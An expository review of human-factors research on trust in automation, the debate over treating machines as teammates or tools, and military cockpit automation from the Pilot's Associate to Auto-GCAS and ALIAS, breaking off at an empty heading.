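By 1997 researchers had recorded enough cases of people relying on machines too much or too little for Parasuraman and Riley to classify them. They called relying too much "misuse" and relying too little "disuse". "Use" was their neutral term for an operator voluntarily switching automation on or off. "Abuse" was a mistake by designers and managers, which may lead operators to misuse or disuse the automation. They found that trust, workload and risk could all influence use, but these factors interacted, and people differed so much that it was hard to predict what any one operator would do.

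Lee and See illustrate misuse with the cruise ship Royal Majesty. Its automated navigation system malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. They illustrate disuse with paper mills, where some operators rejected automatic controllers and lost the benefit of them.

Misuse includes poor monitoring and automation bias, which means accepting a machine's output instead of checking for oneself. Monitoring suffers most when people have other work to do. In experiments that Lee and See review, people whose only task was to watch an automated system noticed almost all its failures. People who also had other tasks missed many failures if the system was highly reliable, and the same happened with experienced pilots and with rare faults. Returning the monitoring task to people for 10 minutes made them substantially better at noticing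 later failures, much as Bainbridge had hoped when she recommended regular periods of manual control.

A general readiness to trust machines did not explain who missed the failures. In one experiment, people who scored high on a questionnaire about complacency towards automation detected 53.4 per cent of failures, compared with 18.7 per cent for those who scored low. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to what the machine can do, but say this needs more research.

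An operator who misses a failure did not necessarily trust the machine too much. Moray argued that checking takes time from other work, so an operator who rarely checks a machine that rarely fails may be dividing their attention well. That operator will still sometimes miss a failure. To call this misuse, an investigator would have to show that checking more often would have been worth the time taken from other work, given what the operator knew beforehand.

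### Performance, process and purpose

In their 2004 review, Lee and See tried to explain what people should base their trust on. They kept three grounds that Lee and Moray had proposed in 1992, which correspond roughly to Muir's predictability, dependability and faith.

Performance is what the machine does, including how reliably it has worked so far. Process is how it works, and whether its methods suit the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it, and whether the operator is using it for that. A driver might trust a lane-keeping system because it has held the lane all morning, because the driver knows it follows painted lines and the lines are clear, or because its designers intended it for motorways and the car is on one.

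Lee and See thought that which of these grounds people start with depends on the information they have. Someone who has read the manual may begin with purpose, while someone who has only watched the machine may begin with performance. People can also use one ground to make guesses about the others. A driver who knows that the system follows painted lines can predict trouble where roadworks have covered them, even if the system has never failed. Trust tends to be more stable when it rests on several grounds than when it rests on one.

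The comparison between trust in machines and trust in people is weakest for purpose. Between people, purpose includes loyalty and goodwill. A machine has no intentions, so the operator relies on those of its designers, although people may attribute motives to a machine that talks. Trust between people is also mutual, since each knows the other is forming an opinion of them.

Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan (2000) compared trust in machines with trust in people. They let people running a simulated plant hand over a pump to an automatic controller or to what they believed was another person, though the same controller ran the pump in both cases. Trust dropped quickly in both cases when the controller performed badly, but it was more closely related to the decision to delegate when people knew they were dealing with a machine. When they thought they were dealing with a person, their decision also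 depended on how trustworthy they believed they appeared.

Lee and See then considered how well trust fits the machine in terms of calibration, resolution and two kinds of specificity. Trust has high functional specificity if the operator distinguishes between parts of the system. Operators in the pasteurisation experiments did this well, since a fault in one automatic controller did not reduce their trust in others that worked independently. Trust has high temporal specificity if it changes as soon as the machine's abilities change. The lag in Lee and Moray's equation measures how far operators fall short of this.

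### The fog example

Trust that is right on average can still be wrong in each situation, as with the lane-keeping system at the roadworks. An invented example shows how much accuracy this can lose. A driver and a camera system each judge whether there is an obstacle ahead. The weather is clear in 80 per cent of cases and foggy in the rest. The camera system is right in 99 per cent of clear cases but only 30 per cent of foggy ones. The driver is right in 90 per cent of clear cases and 70 per cent of foggy ones.

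| Whose judgement counts | Clear (80% of cases) | Foggy (20% of cases) | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the machine's | 99% | 30% | 85.2% |
| Always the driver's | 90% | 70% | 86% |
| The machine's when clear, the driver's in fog | 99% | 70% | 93.2% |
| The driver's when clear, the machine's in fog | 90% | 30% | 78% |

The overall figures are weighted averages. For the machine alone, for example, 0.8 × 99 + 0.2 × 30 = 85.2.

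Suppose the driver believes that the machine is right 85.2 per cent of the time, whatever the weather. That is the machine's average, so the driver's trust is well calibrated overall, but it has no resolution. The driver also knows their own ability in each kind of weather, and follows the machine only when trust exceeds self-confidence. In clear weather self-confidence is 90 per cent, so the driver ignores the machine. In fog it is 70 per cent, so the driver follows the machine when the machine is usually wrong. The result is 78 per cent, the worst in the table, even though the driver is right about the machine's average accuracy and about their own ability.

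A driver can also rely on the machine as often as they should, but in the wrong cases. Under the best strategy, the driver uses the machine in 80 per cent of cases. A driver who used it equally often, but without regard to the weather, would be right only 85.4 per cent of the time.

If a driver identifies the weather correctly nine times out of ten, in both clear weather and fog, and switches between the machine and their own judgement accordingly, they will be right 91.7 per cent of the time. Switching is better than always trusting themselves as long as they identify the weather correctly more than about 53 per cent of the time. A display that warned of poor visibility could therefore be more useful than one that reported the machine's average accuracy.

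Switching helps here because fog affects the machine much more than the driver. If the two did equally well in clear weather and equally badly in fog, switching would make no difference. The National Academies make the same point about people and automation whose performance is highly correlated, and cite conflicting evidence on whether calibrated trust by itself improves results. They also note that it can make sense to rely on a machine that is worse than a person at a task if this frees the person for something more important.

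### Whether trust is a necessary concept

A sceptic could object that none of this requires the concept of trust. Researchers can observe when an operator switches a machine on and whether the operator follows its advice, but they can't observe trust directly. If their only evidence that people trust a machine is that people rely on it, they can't use trust to explain that reliance.

The objection holds for much of the research. The National Academies note that many studies define or measure trust as reliance, or as compliance with the machine's recommendations. Such studies could drop the word "trust" and report the behaviour.

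This criticism is less effective against studies that measure trust separately from reliance. In those studies, Lee and See's distinction between the two has practical consequences. Evidence that a controller works well might persuade an operator who leaves it off out of distrust, but an operator who has no time to set it up needs simpler controls. A record of when the controller was on would not show which remedy to try.

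In Jieun Lee's repetition of the milk-plant experiment, the correlation between trust in the pump and time spent in automatic mode was 0.31. This supports the distinction between trust and reliance, because the correlation should have been much higher if they were the same thing. But it also means that trust ratings alone accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in use. John Lee's model accounted for far more, but it also included self-confidence and individual bias, so its success does not show how much trust contributed to the prediction.

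Trust may be most useful for explaining how operators behave while automation is running. In John Lee's fourth experiment, operators checked the automation more often when they distrusted it. Two operators who leave a controller on all day have relied on it equally by the simplest measure, but the one who distrusts it is more likely to be watching it when it fails.

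## The proposal to treat machines as team members, and the case against it

Researchers who studied trust mostly asked how people judge a machine whose designers have already fixed its behaviour. Around 1990, some researchers began asking what a machine should do to be easier to work with. They took human teams as their model, because members of a good team keep one another informed, accept direction and say when they are in difficulty. Others objected that a machine cannot be a team member and that people should stop calling it one.

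### Automation that acts without telling anyone

*Making intelligent systems team players* (Malin, Schreckenghost and colleagues, 1991) gives guidance, based on a study of software at NASA, for designing software that manages faults in space systems as they occur. *Design for Interaction Between Humans and Intelligent Systems During Real-Time Fault Management* (Malin, Schreckenghost and Thronesbery, 1992), a paper for a 1991 workshop, explains the change of view behind the work. It treats the user as one part of a larger system in which people and computers carry out the task together. Designers therefore had to work out what people and computers needed to know from each other before drawing any screens. Even a clear screen is little help if it doesn't show that the software has dropped one possible cause of a fault from its analysis.

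The American Pilot's Associate programme was trying to build an electronic assistant for fighter pilots at about the same time. But much of the argument for teaming came from airliners, where David Woods, one of Malin's co-authors, was studying cockpit automation with Nadine Sarter. In *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, Woods and Sarter (1998) report that pilots describing incidents asked what the automation was doing, why it was doing it, what it would do next and how to make it stop. They called such automation "strong but sometimes silent", and found that it was hard to direct when time was short.

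They called it an "automation surprise" when the automation did something the crew did not expect, or failed to do something they did expect. Surprises were most likely when the automation acted without having just been instructed to, the crew did not fully understand it, and the displays gave weak feedback. Crews usually discovered their misunderstanding from what the aircraft did rather than from the displays, for instance when it flew past the point where it should have started to descend, and by then they had less time to recover.

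Bainbridge had warned that automatic control can hide a growing fault. When ice builds up on one wing, for example, the autopilot corrects for the lost lift until it can correct no further, and the pilots then take over an aircraft that is suddenly difficult to control. Woods and Sarter added that in a human crew, the pilot at the controls would mention that the aircraft was getting harder to hold, or the other pilot would see the effort and ask about it.

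The comparison gives designers the goal of showing that the automation is struggling before it fails, but no method for achieving it. Woods and Sarter pointed out that an alarm with a fixed threshold tends to sound too early or too late, and that a sound played whenever the automation adjusts the controls would be a nuisance. They wanted displays that show changes and upcoming events and let pilots spot anything abnormal at a glance.

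Pilots also need to be able to act on what better displays show them. Many designers let the user switch the automation off, but this leaves only fully automatic or fully manual control. A pilot who sees one mistake in a computer's plan then has to take over the whole job, often while the situation is getting worse. Woods and Sarter wanted users to be able to correct part of a plan and let the computer continue with the rest. In *How to make automated systems team players*, Christoffersen and Woods (2002) argued that many such systems perform adequately only because the people in them are resourceful enough to make up for machines that communicate poorly.

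Woods and Sarter drew on simulator studies, incident reports, surveys and interviews. This evidence supports their claim that pilots and automation often fail to coordinate, usually without serious consequences. It is weaker support for the remedy of making autopilots more communicative, because they had no such autopilot to compare with the existing ones.

### The blue team in the desert

In *Can computers be teammates?*, Nass, Fogg and Moon (1996) tested whether 56 students at Stanford University would treat a computer as a teammate. The researchers expected that they would, because earlier experiments had found that people apply social rules to computers while knowing that computers do not call for them. For example, people rated a computer's performance more favourably when that computer asked for the rating than when a different computer did.

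Each student ranked 12 items, such as a torch, a compass and a quart of water, by importance for surviving in a desert. The student then exchanged comments on each item with a computer, which displayed its own ranking, and finally ranked the items again. The computer had no expertise. Its program generated the ranking from the student's list by a fixed rule, so that an item the student ranked second came out fifth. Every student therefore faced the same amount of disagreement. The computer's comments were also the same for every student.

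The experimenters told half the students that they were on the "blue team" and would work with the "blue computer". They told the others that each was a "blue individual" who would work with a "green computer". Within each group, they told half the students that they would receive the same evaluation as the computer, and the other half that they would be evaluated only on their own work.

The results below are F-values, which compare the differences between groups with the variation within them. Chance alone would produce an F-value of about 1, and in an experiment of this size a value above about 4 is statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level.

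| What the experimenters measured | Effect of the team label | Effect of the shared evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling part of a team with the computer | 0.88 | 12.46 |
| Seeing oneself as similar to the computer | 0.02 | 10.64 |
| Seeing oneself as cooperative | 0.02 | 27.90 |
| Openness to the computer's influence | 0.02 | 14.34 |
| Rated quality of the computer's information | 0.96 | 8.62 |
| Rated friendliness of the information | 0.62 | 4.92 |
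| Moving one's ranking towards the computer's | 0.23 | 10.80 |

The shared evaluation affected every measure in the table, while the label had no detectable effect. The last row is the most important because it records what the students did, while the others record questionnaire answers. The F-value of 10.80 means the shared evaluation explained about 17 per cent of the variation in how far students moved, leaving aside variation due to the label.

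Nass and colleagues concluded that being in a team with a computer has the same effects as being in a team with a person. But no student in the experiment worked with a person, so the comparison rests on earlier studies of human groups. Some of the results also have a less social explanation, since a student who expects to share the computer's mark has a practical reason to seek agreement with it. This explains the friendliness result less well, because the comments were identical. The label's lack of effect is not conclusive either. Nass and colleagues argued that the sample size did not produce such low F-values, but an experiment with 56 people could easily miss a modest effect.

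They thought designers might use these effects by making people more aware that they depend on the computer. Research on trust suggests caution. The students who shared an evaluation with the computer followed its advice more, although the advice was no better. In an aircraft or a car, a feeling of teamwork that increased reliance without making the system more reliable would cause misuse.

### The ten challenges on one flight

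By 2004 researchers were using "team player" often enough that the term needed a more exact meaning. In *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player" in Joint Human-Agent Activity* (2004), Klein, Woods, Bradshaw, Hoffman and Feltovich started from what people need to work together. People must agree to cooperate, be able to predict one another, be open to one another's direction, and maintain common ground, meaning shared knowledge and assumptions. Klein and his colleagues derived ten challenges for designers from these requirements.

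A hypothetical flight illustrates the challenges. An airliner is approaching its destination at night with ice forming on one wing. A flight computer holds the course and can plan a new one. Halfway through the descent, the airport closes its runway.

**Agreement to cooperate.** Klein and colleagues use the term Basic Compact for the agreement, usually unspoken, that team members make to work together. It commits each member to put shared goals ahead of its own short-term ones, to repair misunderstandings, and to give notice before dropping out. Drivers have such an agreement about the rules of the road, and someone rushing a passenger to hospital may switch on the hazard lights to show that they are no longer following it. On the icy flight, the computer should warn the pilots that it is nearing its limit instead of simply disconnecting when it gets there. Coordination also takes time and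 effort, so another challenge is to limit both. If the computer asked the pilots to approve every small correction, it would keep them fully informed but take up the time they need to fly the plane.

Team members must be mutually predictable. The pilots need to know when the computer will begin the next stage of the descent, and the computer needs some model of what the pilots intend, so that it can treat an early reduction in speed as preparation for a different approach and not as a mistake to correct. Klein and colleagues noticed that making a machine more adaptable can make it less predictable. If the computer learned that one captain liked to descend early, it might surprise the next captain by doing the same.

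**Openness to direction.** The pilots should be able to tell the computer to stay out of cloud for as long as possible without taking over the flying. Klein and colleagues suggest doing this with policies, which are limits on the machine's behaviour that people can change while it is running, without rewriting its program. When the runway closes, pilots and computer also have to negotiate goals. The computer may favour the nearest airport to save fuel, while the pilots want a longer runway because an aircraft with ice on its wings has to land faster. The computer must be able to show which goal it is pursuing and accept a different one. Its plan must also be open to revision, which rules out software that takes in a set of goals and returns a finished plan on the assumption that nothing will change.

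**Common ground.** Klein and colleagues watched an army exercise in which an important event appeared on a large display that everyone could see. The brigade commander could not tell whether one staff member had noticed it, and telephoned to make sure. The same problem arises between a flight computer and its pilots. The computer has to make its status and intentions obvious, pick up signals from the pilots, such as a pause or a burst of rapid inputs, and help to direct their attention. If the ice is getting worse while the pilots are talking to air traffic control, the computer needs some basis for deciding whether to interrupt.

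Klein and colleagues, who made the best-known case for machines as team players, conceded that no automation then in existence or in prospect could enter fully into the kind of agreement that people make with one another. They wrote that some machines might eventually be team members in the way that a young child or a novice is, taking instructions too literally and missing much of what is going on.

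The challenges also conflict with one another. Each signal that adds to common ground also adds to the work of coordination, and a computer that adapts to the pilots' habits becomes somewhat less predictable. Designers therefore have to decide how much of each they want, and the list doesn't help them decide. Klein and colleagues also didn't test the list by building machines that met more or fewer of the challenges. Joe and colleagues (2014) criticized the whole approach more broadly, arguing that designers who wanted team players had relied on simplified, popular ideas of how human teams work.

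### Coactive design

Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014), in *Coactive Design*, turned some of these ideas into a method for designing robots that behave less like remotely operated tools or independent machines and more like teammates who depend on one another. Designers using this method begin with interdependence rather than a level of autonomy. Slides from IHMC (2017), the American research institute where much of this work took place, divide dependencies into required ones, where one party cannot do its part without the other, and opportunistic ones, where the other's help merely makes the result better, quicker or more reliable.

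The designer breaks the job into parts and considers, for each part, who could do it and who could help. A party may be able to do the part reliably, do it unreliably, contribute to it with help, or not do it at all. Wherever one could help another, the designer works out what each must be able to observe, predict and direct. Applied to the icy flight, the analysis might begin like this:

| Part of the job | Who can do it | What the pilots need | What the computer needs |
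|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping the wings level | The computer, until it reaches its limit | To see how much correction it is using, predict when it will run out, and take over gradually | To detect that a pilot has begun to take over |
| Judging how bad the ice is | Neither reliably, because the sensors cover only a few places and the pilots can see only part of the wing | To see what the sensors have measured and where | A way to receive the pilots' report that the ice is thicker than the sensors indicate |
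| Choosing another airport | The computer can compare distance and fuel, and the pilots decide | To see the reasons for its ranking, foresee the fuel left on arrival, and change the criteria | To know that the pilots now want a long runway |

Fitts and colleagues would have given each part to the human or the machine, whichever did it better. The table assigns some parts to both and lists what must be built for them to work together. The second row, for example, calls for a way to enter what a pilot has seen through the window. A designer who had assigned ice detection to the sensors would probably leave that out.

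De Winter and Dodou's complaint that cooperative theories offer no explicit way to decide whether to automate a function is still partly right. Coactive design specifies what support a function needs, but the designer must still judge who should perform it. The method can also be laborious, since a job with 20 parts, two parties and three kinds of requirement raises up to 20 × 2 × 3 = 120 questions, and more people or machines would add to that number.

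### Robots that have nothing to lose

Nass, whose students had so readily felt part of a team with a computer, later became a critic of the idea that robots could be teammates. He and Victoria Groom published their objections in 2007, and Groom (2008), in *What's the Best Role for a Robot?*, restated the case. It rests on research into human teams, whose successful members:

- share a goal
- share mental models, meaning similar working pictures of the task and of one another
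- put the group's needs before their own
- regard depending on others as a good thing
- know their roles and fulfil them
- trust each other.

Groom considered conversation the basis of all six. People use it to find out whether they still share a goal and to repair trust after something goes wrong. In a real conversation, each person forms their own idea of what a message means, infers what the other meant, and checks whether the two interpretations match. In 2008 no robot came close to doing this. Language models have since removed much of that obstacle, and people now hold long conversations with them about shared work.

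They have not removed the problem that a robot has nothing to lose. Members of a human rescue team want to survive, protect each other and find the victims, and each can count on the others to want the same. A robot has a few simple goals that somebody gave it. Even a robot told to avoid danger might drive into a burning space and stay there until it was destroyed. Groom expected human teammates to feel frustrated and even betrayed by this, because they would have assumed the robot had motives that it did not have.

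The objection is that people treat machines socially too easily. Groom cites a study in which half the families who owned a Roomba, a robotic vacuum cleaner, developed a social relationship with it, and anecdotal reports of soldiers grieving for damaged robots. If people respond this way to machines that nobody designed as companions, calling a robot a teammate is likely to raise their expectations further. A robot that talks fluently may raise them even more, so the progress that weakened Groom's point about conversation may have strengthened this one.

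Groom objected to making the robot teammate the goal of a whole field before anyone had compared it with other roles a robot might have, but did not claim that robot teammates were impossible. A robot would not need mental models exactly like a person's, as long as it had something that served the same purpose and that people could recognise.

### High automation with high human control

Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, argues that engineers should not aim to build a machine teammate, even if they could. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (Shneiderman, 2020) begins with a scale like Sheridan and Verplank's, on which more automation means less human control. Shneiderman instead draws human control and computer automation as two separate axes, so that a design can be high on both. A modern camera, for example, focuses and sets the exposure automatically,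 but the photographer chooses the picture, previews the result and can change any setting.

Shneiderman once held the older view. The first edition of his textbook, in 1986, recommended balancing automation against human control, but the 2016 edition recommended ensuring human control while increasing automation, according to slides published by the National Academies. He still thinks some situations need full automation or full human control. An airbag, for instance, has to inflate faster than a person can decide whether to deploy it.

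Treating control and automation as separate axes works best when they concern different functions, as they do in the camera. For a single decision, the trade-off remains, because the flight computer cannot both wait for the pilots' approval before turning towards another airport and turn unless they object. Shneiderman's diagram is a good way to show that pilots can keep substantial control overall in a highly automated aircraft, but a designer can't use it to decide whether the pilots or the computer should have final authority over the turn.

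His other objection, in *Hitting the Books*, an extract from his book *Human-Centered AI*, is that human teammates are very different from computers, which are not responsible participants legally or morally. If a surgeon and a human assistant make a mistake together, an inquiry can question both and a court can hold both to account, but if the assistant is a robot, only the surgeon, the hospital and the manufacturer can answer for it. The word "teammate" may obscure this by suggesting that the machine shares the responsibility, which matters when investigators assign blame after a crash.

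Shneiderman prefers the terms "supertools" and "tele-bots" for powerful devices under human control. A *Book Review* from HFES, the American society for human factors researchers, remarks that tele-bots bring Sheridan's work to mind. The comparison is apt, because in 1967 Ferrell and Sheridan had in mind a device that acts at a distance on a person's instructions. In this respect, critics of the teammate idea are defending supervisory control, with much better displays and much more capable machines.

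### What the dispute is about

Much of the disagreement is about words. Coactive design requires a machine to be observable, predictable and directable, and Shneiderman wants one that is comprehensible, predictable and controllable. An engineer could give the icy aircraft a display of how hard the autopilot was working, a forecast of when it would reach its limit and a way to change its plan. Both sides would approve, though supporters of coactive design would call the result a better teammate and Shneiderman would call it a better tool.

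The choice of words might still affect how much operators rely on the machine, how the manufacturer advertises it, or what a jury thinks of the operator. These are factual questions, and experiments can address some of them. In the blue-team experiment, an early example, the label made no measurable difference. This result does not support the fear that the word alone misleads people, or the hope that it makes them cooperate. But the students heard the label only once, from an experimenter, in a session of about 50 minutes, and years of advertising might have a different effect.

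Even if everyone used the same words, they would still disagree on other points, such as whether the machine should model the operator. Shneiderman's three properties all concern what the person can understand and do. Klein and colleagues, and later Johnson and colleagues, also want the machine to observe and predict the person. In a car, a camera could follow the driver's eyes, and a computer could delay a message because the driver is looking at a cyclist. The delay might prevent a distraction, but it also makes the car harder to predict, because the driver can no longer be sure there is nothing to report when the car is silent.

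Another disagreement is about initiative. Klein and colleagues want a machine that can take part in negotiating goals and can signal that it is unable or unwilling to go on. Many people would not expect this of a tool, although existing machines already do a little of it. In normal operation, for example, an Airbus's flight-control computers prevent the pilot from banking the aircraft beyond a set angle. Whether a machine is called a tool or a teammate, its designers have to decide for each command whether the machine may resist it and whether the operator can overrule the machine.

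One reply to critics of teaming is in the National Academies' 2022 report, which keeps the team as a frame for design but leaves people in charge of it, for practical as well as ethical reasons. This partly answers Shneiderman's objection, because the members of a team don't have to be equals. A police officer may depend on a dog and call it a partner, but no one thinks the dog could be held responsible in court. Leaving people in charge doesn't address Groom's objection that people will expect too much of a machine teammate. People know from long experience what a dog can and cannot do, but they have no such experience with a new kind of machine.

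ARLIS (2021), a research laboratory at the University of Maryland, proposed a model of teamwork that describes the person, the AI system, the team and the organisation separately. It acknowledged that the AI systems of the time might not be able to do some of what the model required. On this view, the idea of a team is a specification for future machines, and a designer can use it without claiming that any present machine is a teammate. That use is defensible, but it is easy to forget once the word appears in a product's name.

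Johnson and Vera (2019) gave a more ambitious reply in *No AI Is an Island*, arguing that the more intelligent a machine is, the more it needs skills for working with people. Woods and Sarter's work on airliners suggests why they may be right. A computer that chooses its own route can surprise pilots in many more ways than a simple autopilot that holds a heading, and when it does, the pilots have to reconstruct a longer chain of decisions. As the computer is given more authority, it becomes harder to supervise unless it also gets better at showing what it is doing.

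### Supervision or teaming for foundation models

The argument changed with foundation models, which are AI systems trained on vast amounts of data to do many different tasks. They can behave differently even when given the same instructions. In *Human control of AI systems*, Tsamados, Floridi and Taddeo (2024) compared supervisory control and teaming as ways to keep such systems under human control, using examples mainly from defence and security. They concluded that control is better understood as something people and machines produce together than as something a human supervisor exercises alone.

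Their conclusion is easiest to accept where supervision was already weak. The supervisor of a remote arm could usually see whether it had done its job. Someone who asks a foundation model to assess a threat or plan a route through defended airspace may have no quick way to check the answer, which can be plausible but wrong. Checking it thoroughly may take as long as doing the work without help. Bainbridge's fifth irony applies here almost unchanged. A person who helps develop the plan and can question each step is more likely to find a mistake than one who sees only the finished plan.

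Foundation models also change which of the ten challenges are difficult. They can discuss goals in ordinary language, revise a plan after an objection and respond to a hint, all of which Klein and colleagues considered far beyond the machines of 2004. Predictability, however, has become harder to achieve, because nobody can learn everything a foundation model might do, whereas a pilot with enough training can learn the modes of an autopilot. Conversation only partly makes up for this, because a model's fluent description of what it will do may not match what it does.

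If people and machines exercise control together, it is also harder to say who was in control when something went wrong. Tsamados and colleagues describe how good decisions come about, but Shneiderman asks who is responsible, and the answer has to be a named person. Designers can accommodate both if they separate the process of reaching a decision from responsibility for it. A commander could spend an hour debating and revising a plan with a foundation model, while separate software enforces limits of the kind Klein and colleagues called policies, such as a boundary that no aircraft may cross without the commander's order. The model could generate a proposal to cross the boundary and arguments for it, but the aircraft would not cross until the commander gave the order, and the commander would be responsible for the decision.

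## Combat pilots, from cockpit assistants to uncrewed wingmen, 1986 to 2026

### Pilot's Associate

Military engineers were building an electronic colleague for fighter pilots long before Klein and colleagues listed what such a colleague would need. The US Air Force ran the Pilot's Associate programme with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. They wanted a system that would analyse the aircraft and its surroundings and recommend tactics in flight. Cox (2009), in *A UAV Pilot's Associate*, dates the programme to 1986–1992. *The Pilot's Associate* (1987) describes a network of cooperating expert systems, programs that apply rules drawn from specialists' knowledge.

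Suppose an enemy radar switches on ahead. One program tracks the aircraft's condition, such as its fuel and any damage, while another identifies the radar and assesses how dangerous it is. A tactical planner proposes a response to the immediate threat, and a mission planner works out how this would affect the rest of the route. An executive program coordinates the others, and an interface program selects the information shown to the pilot.

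The proposals were useful only if they served the pilot's goal, so the system also had to infer the pilot's intent. A pilot who turns and descends when the radar comes on might be escaping from it or preparing to attack it, and each requires different information. A pilot under threat has little time to answer questions, although asking would be more reliable than guessing.

The US Army applied the idea to helicopters in the Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate, a five-year, $80 million programme. *User Acceptance of an Intelligent User Interface* (Miller, 1999) explains how the programme's software tracked what the crew was doing. The software held a network of tasks that a crew might perform, adapted before take-off to the day's mission, and used sensor readings and the pilots' actions to mark tasks as started or finished. If the sensors detected an unexpected enemy, the software activated a task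 called "actions on contact" and rearranged the displays. Threat symbols replaced navigation symbols, the map zoomed in, and pop-up windows moved to where they would hide as little as possible.

Sensors miss some threats, such as rifle fire, so the software also compared the pilots' behaviour with stored patterns. If the pilots swerved, swung a weapon round and began talking on the radio, it could infer that they were under attack even if the sensors had detected no enemy.

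The Army's version also let the crew see and correct these inferences, which was new. Four lit buttons on each pilot's panel showed the software's view of the mission, the most important task for each of the two pilots, and the software's own most important task. A pilot could press a button to replace a wrong inference. The buttons anticipated two of the ten challenges by making the software's view of the situation visible and letting people redirect it.

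Eight pilots, in four crews, tried the system in a full-mission simulator in early 1998. Each crew flew two long missions with the associate and two without it. On a standard workload questionnaire, the average score was 57 points without the associate and 46 with it. Pilots also rated themselves about half a point more effective with it, on a five-point scale. Better hardware can't explain these differences, because the advanced sensors and targeting equipment were the same on all four missions.

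The pilots said that the system usually recognised when they meant to deal with an enemy, but sometimes switched to "actions on contact" when they intended to fly past. Most still found the buttons of considerable use, and all eight left every display function on, although they could have switched any off. Miller suggests that pilots tolerated the errors because the system was predictable and the buttons showed its assumptions about what they were doing.

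Miller also takes the pilots' decision to leave everything on as a sign of trust. It shows reliance, but pilots testing new software may feel expected to use it. The results were the pilots' own ratings, which Miller reported before the team had finished analysing how well the crews performed. For lack of time and money, the simulator also omitted the function that would have divided tasks between the crew and the software. The trial therefore supports the associate as a manager of displays, but provides little evidence about the part that most resembled a colleague.

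### Automatic ground-collision avoidance

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System takes control away from the pilot, whereas the associates gave advice and left the crew in control. The Air Force introduced the system into its F-16 fleet in September 2014, according to Wright-Patterson Air Force Base.

The Air Force's collision avoidance system is meant to prevent crashes in which nothing is wrong with the aircraft. A pilot may black out in a hard turn, or become disoriented and not realise that the aircraft is diving. In *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015) explain why warnings had not solved the problem. An unconscious pilot can't respond to a warning, a disoriented one may respond wrongly, and false alarms lead pilots to distrust the warnings.

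The system's computer compares the aircraft's position with a stored map of the terrain. It repeatedly calculates the path the aircraft would take if it began a recovery at once, rolling its wings level and then pulling up at 5 G. The computer flies the recovery only when that path is about to touch the ground, and then returns control to the pilot.

A simplified calculation shows why the computer needs to project a path and can't just check the height. Once the wings are level, the aircraft pulls up along an arc with a radius of roughly:

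R = v² / (g(n − 1))

Here v is the speed, g is the acceleration due to gravity and n is the G-load. At 250 metres a second and 5 G, the radius is about 1,600 metres. An aircraft diving at an angle θ loses R(1 − cos θ) in height before it levels out, which is about 210 metres in a 30-degree dive and 800 metres in a 60-degree one. A system that always acted at 800 metres would be just in time for the steep dive, but in the shallow dive it would take control almost five seconds earlier than necessary, when the pilot might be lining up on a target.

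The designers had three rules, in order of priority: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid the collision. Avoiding the collision was the system's main purpose, but it came last because pilots can switch off a system that impedes them, and it prevents no crashes when it is off.

To find out how long the system should wait before starting a recovery, test pilots flew towards terrain in different conditions and pulled up when they reached the limit of their own comfort. They rated their anxiety afterwards, which showed whether they had pulled up earlier or later than they intended. Previous designers had defined a nuisance by distance from the ground, but this team used time and found that a single equation approximated the limit. The system has to act within what the team called the "nuisance budget", the interval between the moment when pilots stop regarding a recovery as premature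 and the last moment when it would still work.

Waiting also avoids the excess of false alarms that Parasuraman and Riley described. An alert pilot would normally have pulled up before the system activates, so if it takes over, the pilot probably needed it.

Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots about why they trusted the system. The most important reason was that it did not give false alarms. The pilots had also seen it work reliably in tests, and it flew the recovery they had learned in training and would have flown themselves. They could see when it was about to act because two chevrons on the head-up display move toward each other as the limit approaches. The system is at level 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale for a conscious pilot, who has a short time to prevent the action by pulling up, and effectively at level 7 for an unconscious pilot.

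Test pilots had unusually good opportunities to learn about Auto-GCAS. Niedober (2014), who studied the system's engineers, attributes much of its success to how closely their culture fit the test pilots'. Ordinary squadron pilots may never experience an activation, so they have to judge the system partly by what others say. In *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust*, Ho, Sadler and colleagues (2017) therefore asked F-16 pilots about stories and reputation as well as the interface and their own flying.

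Lyons told Air University, the Air Force's centre for professional education, that pilots had not really liked the idea of a system that took full control, but that it had saved four of them since 2014. One was a foreign student training with the Arizona Air National Guard. AOPA, an American pilots' association, reports that the student rolled and began to pull while watching the instructor's aircraft, then blacked out. The Air Force later released the cockpit footage of the recovery.

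The system's success could lead to a different problem. The designers intended it to prevent up to 98 per cent of crashes of this kind. A pilot who believes that it will always work might fly lower and more aggressively, perhaps using the chevrons to judge how much room is left. Lyons and colleagues raise this as a risk but do not report that pilots were doing it. If they did, the 98 per cent figure would no longer apply, because it comes from past accidents among pilots who flew without the system.

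### ALIAS

DARPA's Aircrew Labor In-Cockpit Automation System (ALIAS) was a much broader attempt to automate a crew member's work than the collision-avoidance system, which performs one familiar manoeuvre in one kind of emergency. DARPA describes ALIAS as a removable kit that could fly an existing aircraft from take-off to landing, monitor its condition and carry out emergency procedures, while a smaller crew supervised by touch and voice.

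In October 2018 Lieutenant Colonel Carl Ott of the US Army used the system to fly a helicopter at Fort Eustis, Virginia, three days after he first used its tablet. During the hour-long flight the helicopter flew close to the ground, avoided wires, adjusted a landing to miss a vehicle and hovered in place. DARPA (2018) quotes Ott as saying that the system frees the pilot for "more of the mission commander type role", though the pilot can still change the route or the plan. The programme's manager compared the system to a co-pilot.

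Ott learned the controls in only three days, but was the head of flight testing for an Army aviation directorate and had rehearsed the mission in a simulator. The demonstration shows that an expert can learn the system quickly, but not how well an average pilot would recognise a bad plan or take over after months of letting the system fly.

ALIAS engineers also automated smaller tasks. A briefing published by the FAA (2022), the American aviation regulator, describes an aid called Death Claw, which took over the last stage of aiming an aircraft's gun. It was tested on a modified F-16 in November 2017. The briefing recommends introducing such features one at a time, so that pilots can see each one work before the next is added. Pilots came to accept collision avoidance in a similar way, though seeing features work one by one teaches them little about how the features will work together.

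In February 2022 a Black Hawk helicopter with ALIAS equipment made a test flight with nobody on board. The comparison with a co-pilot describes the work ALIAS can do better than it describes its relationship with the crew, because a co-pilot assists a pilot and ALIAS completed this flight without one.

### Trust in a dogfight

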